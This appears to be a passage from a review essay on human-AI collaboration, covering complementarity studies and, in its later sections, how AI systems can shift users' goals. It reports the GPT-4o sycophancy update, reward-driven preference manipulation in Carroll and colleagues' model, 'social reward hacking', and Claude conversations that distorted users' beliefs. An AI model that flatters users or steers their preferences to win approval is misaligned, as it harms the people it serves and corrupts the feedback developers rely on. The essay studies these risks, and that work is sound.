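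Responsivity did not clearly improve joint performance in this study. Mayer and colleagues still reasonably regard the result as good news, since designers can apparently make an agent more likeable without harming the team.

The preference could still affect results over a longer period, because people outside a laboratory can stop using an agent they dislike. Suppose a pair earns 60 points a day with either agent, and the person earns 40 alone. If people use the considerate agent on 80% of days and the inconsiderate one on 40%, the daily averages are 56 and 48 points. Mayer and colleagues' rounds lasted three minutes and nobody could play without the agent, so the game could not show this effect.

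The agent also had little chance to misunderstand the person in this game, because both players wanted points, each target had a fixed value, and a click showed exactly what the person intended. Responsivity may help more when the AI has to find out what the person wants, as with the tenant's facts or the registrar's uncertain dates.

### Feeling helped and being helped

Two other experiments seem at first to show that responsivity makes people happier without improving their results. In *Exploring user experience and performance of a tedious task through human–agent relationship* (Zhou, Bian and colleagues, 2023), 16 students sorted parcels on a virtual assembly line by pressing the right number for each one. A new parcel arrived every six seconds. In some rounds, a virtual partner encouraged the student after six correct parcels in a row, urged more care after a mistake, and commented on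 how the student handled events such as a colleague's suggestion to leave work early. In other rounds, it gave no such feedback.

The students rated their closeness to the responsive partner at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.4 for the silent one. They sorted parcels about as accurately with both partners. Recordings of electrical activity in the brain, taken with a headband, suggested that they were slightly less attentive with the responsive partner, perhaps because its remarks distracted them.

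The partner had no information that could help anyone sort a parcel, and its designers did not intend it to help directly with the task. Its remarks could improve accuracy only by motivating people in an easy, dull job. For this reason, and because it had only 16 participants, the experiment provides little evidence about whether useful adaptation improves joint performance. It is more useful as a warning about measurement, because a questionnaire on closeness would have ranked the responsive partner well ahead even though the sorting was no better.

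*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) reports that sharing beliefs about a teammate's goals boosts the perception of collaboration but not performance. In the study, 279 people each played a worker who walked to one of several stations while an agent tried to fetch the right tool by guessing the destination from the worker's movements. Some participants could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, some could see them by pressing a button, and the rest could not see them.

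The three groups needed about the same number of steps and amount of time. Their satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly either, despite the paper's subtitle. The benefit appeared only in written comments, where people who could see the agent's beliefs more often described trying to steer it. A language model sorted those comments into themes, and one of the researchers checked the results.

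The agent adapted to the worker in the same way in all three groups. Only observability varied, so the experiment is evidence about displays, not responsivity. A display may also have had little to add. Each time the worker stepped away from a station, the agent multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled the rest. If only two equally likely stations were left, one such step would raise the other station's probability to about 95.2%. The agent acted on any probability above 95%, so it could choose a station after a single clear step, whether or not the worker could see what it believed.

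### The price of extra turns

In the tenant's case, good questions raised the share of facts conveyed and left the AI's accuracy unchanged. But accuracy may not stay the same when a person conveys the facts over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece at a time. Performance was 39% lower on average than with a single complete instruction.

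The models did nearly as well as usual when they received all the pieces in one message, so splitting the information was not the main problem. They tended to guess at missing details early in the conversation and keep those guesses after the user supplied the facts. Most of the loss in performance came from greater unreliability, with the same model doing well in one conversation and badly in another.

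If the accuracy of the tenant's AI fell by that much, it would drop from 95% to about 58%. Even with 85% of the facts conveyed, the pair would succeed in only 0.85 × 0.58 × 0.70, or about 34% of cases, which is worse than the original 40%. The questions would raise the pair's success rate only if accuracy stayed above 67%.

Current models probably lose less, since agents now solve almost all the problems in τ²-Bench, which require long exchanges with a simulated customer. Laban and colleagues tested whether models can revise an answer when new facts arrive, which a responsive system must be able to do, but they did not compare responsive models with unresponsive ones. A system that asks questions but cannot revise its answers is interactive without being responsive, and it may be worse than one that asks for everything at the start.

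CollabLLM's user study suggested that training can help a model use extra turns well. But the training changed the whole model, including how it wrote, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the model's questions.

### When a pair does better than either member

Complementarity is a harder standard than an improvement in joint performance. Good questions could raise the tenant's success from 40% to 57%, while the AI, given all the facts, would be right 95% of the time. The pair would do much better than before but still worse than the AI alone. This comparison can be unfair, because the AI reaches 95% only after someone has worked out which facts matter. In Bean and colleagues' trial, doctors did this when they wrote the cases.

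The comparison makes more sense where both parties can see the same material, such as a scan. The best-known summary of such research is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, and results were better when people and AI created something, such as a text. Pairs tended to gain when the person was the stronger party and lose when the AI was.

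Later reviews cover newer studies but do not overturn the earlier finding. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) examined 140 studies, 87 of which compared clinicians working with and without AI. Results favoured working with AI in 76 of those 87. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because outperforming clinicians alone is easier than achieving complementarity, which also requires outperforming the AI alone. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone, so nearly half could not have detected complementarity. The review cites a separate analysis of 52 clinical studies that found complementarity uncommon.

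Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) come closer to the relational view in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*. After reviewing 104 experiments and field studies, they argue that people and AI work best together when the interaction supports coordination, for example by letting people form accurate expectations of the AI and adjust how much they delegate. However, they did not rate the studies' quality because the methods varied too much. Their conclusion is an informed judgement about a mixed literature and does not establish that coordination made the successful teams succeed.

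In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out mathematically what complementarity requires. For each yes-or-no decision, such as whether a scan shows an injury, they record whether the person was right at first, whether the AI was right, and whether the final decision was right. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, 101 means that the person was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the final decision was right.

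If the final decision never departs from an answer on which the two agree, only their disagreements matter. The pair then does better than both members exactly when:

- *P*(101) > *P*(010)
- *P*(011) > *P*(100)

For the pair to outperform the AI (the upper condition), people must correct the AI's mistakes more often than they overrule its correct decisions. For the pair to outperform the person (the lower condition), the person must accept the AI's good corrections more often than its bad ones. Neither condition includes overall accuracy.

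People do sometimes reject an answer that they and the AI both gave. To allow for that, one subtracts the cases in which this repaired a shared error from those in which it spoiled a shared success. The general conditions are:

- *P*(101) − *P*(010) > *P*(110) − *P*(001)
- *P*(011) − *P*(100) > *P*(110) − *P*(001)

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table follow from their published counts.

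| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Doctors switched when only the AI was right | Doctors held firm when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
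| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

Complementarity appeared in the last three studies, where the doctors alone were at least as accurate as the AI. It did not appear in the four where the AI was better, which matches the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

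Their own counts suggest instead that the problem was stubbornness more than deference. In the four unsuccessful studies, doctors who were right when the AI was wrong nearly always kept their answer. Joint results suffered because doctors also kept their answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. With the knee scans, doctors kept a correct answer against the AI 202 times and a wrong one 238 times. The procedure probably contributed, since people may be reluctant to abandon a diagnosis they have just given.

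None of the seven studies varied how responsive the AI was. In each, the AI gave an answer and the doctor decided what to do with it. The success with spinal X-rays therefore shows that a pair can achieve complementarity without a responsive AI, at least when the two make different mistakes.

The conditions indicate what a responsive AI would have to achieve. In the knee study, the pair would have outperformed the AI if doctors had accepted its correction in 47 more of those 238 cases, or about one in five. A responsive AI might persuade them by asking which feature of the scan had led to their diagnosis and pointing out what they had missed. But if it were equally persuasive when it was wrong, doctors would also give up about 40 of the 202 correct answers they had defended. The pair would then have a net gain of only about seven correct decisions and remain well behind the AI. Campagner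 and colleagues want systems to show how uncertain they are about each case, because a persuasive explanation can make people accept bad advice as well as good.

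## When interaction changes the person's goals

If an AI system persuades a doctor to change a diagnosis, the doctor can often find out later whether the change was right. A change of goal is harder to check. Suppose a baker wants to open one small shop and asks an AI system to help with the business plan. Over a month of conversations, the plan grows to include a second shop, then investors, then a chain. By the end, the baker and the AI agree on every page, and the baker would give the AI the top score on a questionnaire about how well it understood the baker's aims.

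The AI would have scored the same if it had dropped the chain and planned one shop. Suppose both goals are placed on a scale from 0 (one shop) to 10 (a national chain), with the baker at 1 and the AI's plan at 8. The gap of 7 closes if the AI moves to 1, if the baker moves to 8, or if they meet at 4. A measure of agreement records only the gap, so researchers also need to know where each side started to tell these outcomes apart. To blame or credit the AI for the baker's move, they need some idea of what the baker would have come to want without it. Even then, they could not be sure the change was bad, because the baker may have learned that one shop could never pay the rent.

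### Scoring higher by changing the user

An assistance game takes the person's goal as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their model has the usual states, *S*, and actions, *A*, and adds a set *Θ* of states of mind that the person could be in. Each state of mind *θ* covers anything that affects how the person judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function, *R_θ*. The transition function is:

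*T*(*s_t+1*, *θ_t+1* | *s_t*, *θ_t*, *a_t*)

The transition function gives the joint probability of the next situation and the person's next state of mind, given the AI's current action. That action can therefore change the standard by which the person judges the AI's next one.

Suppose the AI works with the baker for two weeks. While the baker wants one shop, a week of help with the shop is worth 5 to the baker, and a week of talk about a chain is worth −2. But a week of that talk makes the baker want a chain, and work on the chain in the second week is then worth 14.

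| What the AI does | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total as the baker feels it | Total by the first goal | Total by the last goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the shop | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Promotes the chain | −2 | 14 | 12 | −4 | 28 |

If designers train the AI to maximise the baker's satisfaction week by week, it will promote the chain. This can happen without the AI planning to manipulate anyone, since training only has to favour behaviour that scored well before. Promoting the chain is the worse choice by the baker's first goal but much better by the last. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous because no course of action is best by every reward function the person might come to have.

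In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob rates the first at −100, but it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. By the third step, the later ratings outweigh the first. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective, because each click comes from users as they are at that moment.

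Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives, because the system no longer has time to recover the early loss. It leaves others, such as the incentive to show clickbait, which gets clicks immediately. Only a system that plans further ahead would account for the trust that clickbait loses.

The model can show when an AI would gain by changing someone, but not whether the change is harmful. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe cases where the influence seems welcome. The baker's numbers would also fit a patient who hates the first week of physiotherapy but is glad of the second.

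### How an AI's bias passes to people

People do drift towards the AI systems they work with, at least in small judgements. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested 1,401 people in a series of experiments. In the first, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. The experiment had three stages:

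1. Fifty people answered "more sad" for 53% of the sets, which is a slight bias.
2. A neural network learned from their 5,000 answers, and then answered "more sad" for about 65% of new sets.
3. Fifty other people judged each set, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. Beforehand they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network they did so 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block of trials.

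The figures for the third stage count people's first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer to that set. People had therefore learned to judge faces as sadder, rather than copying the network's answer.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers and switched 3% of them towards "sad", it reproduced the 3% bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because the best guess is always the more common answer if nothing else in the data predicts it.

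For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people who had studied the first group's answers. These people answered "more sad" about 55% of the time. The researchers also misled two further groups about whether the answers came from an AI or a person. The table shows how far each group of 50 moved towards "more sad" from its initial judgements.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Average shift (percentage points) |
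|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 |
| AI | Person | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 2.5 |
| People | Person | 0.9 (not significant) |

People were influenced both by the other party's answers and by whether it was labeled as an AI or a person. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI and 11% of the time if they knew it was a person.

The comparison between AI and people is imperfect because the network was far more biased than the people who replaced it. A person with an equally strong bias might pass on much of it, as the second row of the table suggests. The claim that the bias would keep growing over further rounds is also an inference, because the people in the experiment's third stage never supplied data to retrain the network.

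Glickman and Sharot replicated the main effect in other tasks. In one, 120 people estimated what share of dots was moving right. A program that overstated the share by 25 points shifted people's estimates by about 2 points. In a follow-up, 50 people who worked only with that program ended up with a bias of about 5 points. An accurate program cut people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were equally large.

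A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change.

This is good evidence that people absorb an AI system's errors without noticing how much. But Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the effect lasts, and a judgement about faces is not a goal. The baker might defend the idea of one shop more stubbornly than a guess about dots, or less stubbornly because nobody can prove the idea right.

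### The update that flattered everyone

An AI can also push people further in the direction they were already going. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or please a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

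Users soon complained, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations in praise of hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last phase of training, several reward signals rate the model's replies, and the model becomes more likely to produce replies that rate highly. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

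A small change in weights can have that effect. Suppose the baker asks whether the business plan is sound. A candid reply scores 8 for quality and 4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, the candid reply scores 8 − 4*w* overall and the flattering one 6 + 3*w*. The candid reply scores higher until *w* reaches 2/7, or about 29%. If the designers raise the weight on approval from 25% to 30%, training starts to favour flattery.

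Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the few users who tried the update liked it. None of the company's usual pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reaction over the testers' concerns. By Sunday 27 April it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

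The episode was a failure of responsivity in a highly interactive system. ChatGPT adapted to what its users rated highly, but adapting effectively to someone who asks whether a plan is sound includes telling them when it isn't. Its adaptation was also collective, so ratings from people who enjoyed flattery changed the replies to people who wanted criticism. OpenAI did not get the model it wanted either. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models has a section against sycophancy.

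OpenAI did not publish evidence of how the update changed what people believed or wanted, or separate the effect of the new signal from that of the other changes. The case shows that approval can mislead developers, but it provides less evidence of how far users' goals moved.

### Conversations in which users hand over their judgement

Sycophancy continued after that update. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a mental health review, summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and others, which found that sycophantic replies were common across leading models. Such replies could make people less willing to accept responsibility and repair a quarrel, and more inclined to trust and prefer the AI. Wanting to make up with a friend is much closer to a goal than a judgement about faces is, so this is more direct evidence that an AI's agreement can change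 what people set out to do.

The largest study of real use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could weaken a person's control over their own life: the AI might distort the person's beliefs about reality, the person might leave moral judgements to the AI, or the person might let it take actions that ought to express their own values.

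Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

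The AI usually distorted users' beliefs by endorsing what they already thought, and seldom by making things up. Users rarely pushed back. Some had it confirm increasingly elaborate stories of persecution. Others asked whether a partner was abusive and accepted its answer, or had it write their messages to a partner word for word and came back for the next one.

Sharma and colleagues call these cases potential harm, because a transcript seldom reveals a person's real values. They found signs of actual harm less often. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that did not reflect their values. Many of these users had sent a message the AI drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

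Users' ratings were a poor indicator of harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted distorted beliefs. Approval fell below average only when people had acted against their values, and often said so. An AI company that relied on such ratings would learn about the harms people regret but miss the ones they don't recognise.

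Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training in place of human raters. Choosing the reply it scored highest from up to 32 candidates neither increased nor substantially reduced the share of replies that encouraged users to hand over their judgement. Raw user ratings, by contrast, might reward such replies.

The rates are rough. The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it would miss regret that came a week later. The classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Labelling every conversation "mild" would also meet it if severe cases were rare. Among conversations that users rated, the share that were troubling rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. The people who left ratings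 may have changed, for example, or users may have grown more comfortable confiding in an AI.

### Influence that people ask for

Even so, an AI need not leave people's goals alone. All collaboration involves influence, and an adviser who never changed anyone's mind would be of little use. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an AI tutor or a therapy chatbot. People who worked with Glickman and Sharot's accurate program became more accurate. A baker who has never worked out what a lease would cost may want an AI to say that the plan will fail.

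Sharma and colleagues make similar allowances. They do not consider it harmful in itself to defer to an expert, or to lose a skill one no longer needs, such as navigating by the stars. They give the best rating to an AI that helps people clarify their own values, but consider it a problem when the AI supplies those values.

Developers can also take precautions. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to treat problems with personality and honesty as reasons to delay a launch, and to give more weight to testers' doubts when the metrics look good. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction, and having the AI check from time to time whether the person is happy with how things are going.

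These replies defeat any general objection to influence, but they do not show that people are influenced in the ways they would ask for. OpenAI's safeguards should catch another model that flatters everyone, but they are less likely to catch one that moves each baker slightly towards a chain, since each reply would look reasonable. In *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) similarly argue that regulation based on risk assessments at fixed intervals suits harms that appear all at once, whereas these harms build up gradually through sustained use.

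### Alignment within a relationship

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) calls for researchers to study a person and an AI together over time. It defines socioaffective alignment as aligning an AI with a person's goals while accounting for how each influences the other in the relationship. The usual approach treats the person's goals as the target and their feedback as the measure of success, but the AI can change both over a long relationship.

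Kirk and colleagues expect this to matter more as AI systems remember their users and act on their behalf. Such a system becomes harder to replace, and people take advice more readily from someone they feel close to. An AI might then use social cues to shape a person's preferences in ways that earn it a short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the person's long-term well-being. Kirk and colleagues call this social reward hacking. As with the flattering update, it can happen without anyone intending it.

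They set out three dilemmas, each linked to a basic psychological need. The competence dilemma is whether an AI should give people what they want now or make them work for what will benefit them later. If the AI writes the baker's cash-flow forecast every month, the baker gets the forecast but never learns to make one. The autonomy dilemma is how a choice can remain someone's own when the AI has helped form the preferences behind it. The relatedness dilemma concerns other people. An AI that always sympathises might ease the baker's loneliness but also make an argument with a business partner harder to bear.

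Kirk and colleagues' framework identifies what to look for, but they do not explain how to settle the dilemmas, and they present no experiment of their own. Dohnány et al. give a more specific account of how such a relationship can go wrong. They argue that a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases can reinforce each other until harmful beliefs harden and the user withdraws from others.

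### Tests for acceptable influence

The simplest test is whether the AI served the goal the person started with. This test would have stopped the AI from promoting the chain, but it also prevents people from learning. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man named Charlie. If Charlie begins by endorsing an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot will encourage it, even if he was about to question it himself.

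The test also does not always prevent influence. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants badly to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that followed his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him in that life, even though it made him miserable.

Another standard is how a person's goals would have changed without the AI. This allows for natural changes of mind, but nobody can observe what the baker would have wanted by June without the conversations. It also gives the AI no credit for helping someone find a better goal than they would have found alone.

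Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test called unambiguous desirability. An AI may follow a course of action only if every version of the person that could result would rate it at least as highly as no help. In the baker's case, promoting the chain for two weeks fails the test because the baker who wants one shop rates it at −4. Suppose the baker who wants a chain would rate a week's help with the shop at 1. Two weeks of help with the shop would then pass the test, because the baker who wants one shop rates it at 10 and the baker who wants a chain rates it at 2.

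The test can be far too strict. If the baker who wants a chain of shops considered work on a single shop a waste of time, worth −1, helping with the shop for two weeks would also fail. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the test will often rule out everything except doing nothing, as it does for Bob.

It can also be too lax, because it compares totals, which lets useful help offset unwelcome influence. Suppose the AI promotes the chain in the first week and helps with the shop in the second. The baker who wants one shop rates this at −2 + 5 = 3, and the baker who wants a chain rates it at 14 + 1 = 15. Both totals are above zero, so the AI passes, although it has changed the baker's goal in a way the baker did not want.

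Other tests look at the person's freedom instead of the outcome. In *LCAM*, a conceptual framework for conversational AI, Reani and Tian (2026) argue that alignment requires more than satisfying a user's preference. The user must also be able to evaluate, question, resist or reject what the system produces. They distinguish underfit, where a system gives too little support, from overreach, where its support is too intimate, authoritative or controlling. A designer can apply this by, for instance, having the AI state that the chain was its own suggestion and keep a record of the original plan. But the freedom to resist is of little use to people who don't notice the influence, and participants in the dot experiment noticed it least when it was misleading them.

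Kirk and colleagues want systems that help people reflect on the relationship and recognise patterns in it that they would not endorse if they were aware of them. This standard comes closest to what most people mean by fair influence. It permits the physiotherapist's bullying but rules out flattery that works only when the person doesn't notice it.

Its weakness is that the answer depends on when the baker reflects. Beforehand, the baker has not yet learned what the AI might teach, which is Charlie's problem again, and afterwards the AI has already influenced the baker's judgment. Most of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who had adopted distorted beliefs kept them. They would probably have endorsed the change, so their endorsement could not show that it was acceptable.

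One could ask instead what the baker would think with full information and no pressure, but nobody can consult that version of the baker, so the system's developer would have to decide the answer. The developer's values could then replace the baker's while being described as the baker's better judgement.

Carroll and colleagues mention the more modest possibility of letting people state preferences about how their own preferences may change. At the outset, the baker might tell the AI that it can be blunt about money but shouldn't argue for a bigger business. The AI would have had no part in setting that limit. But if the baker lifted it after a month of conversations, it would again be hard to tell whether the idea came from the baker or the AI.
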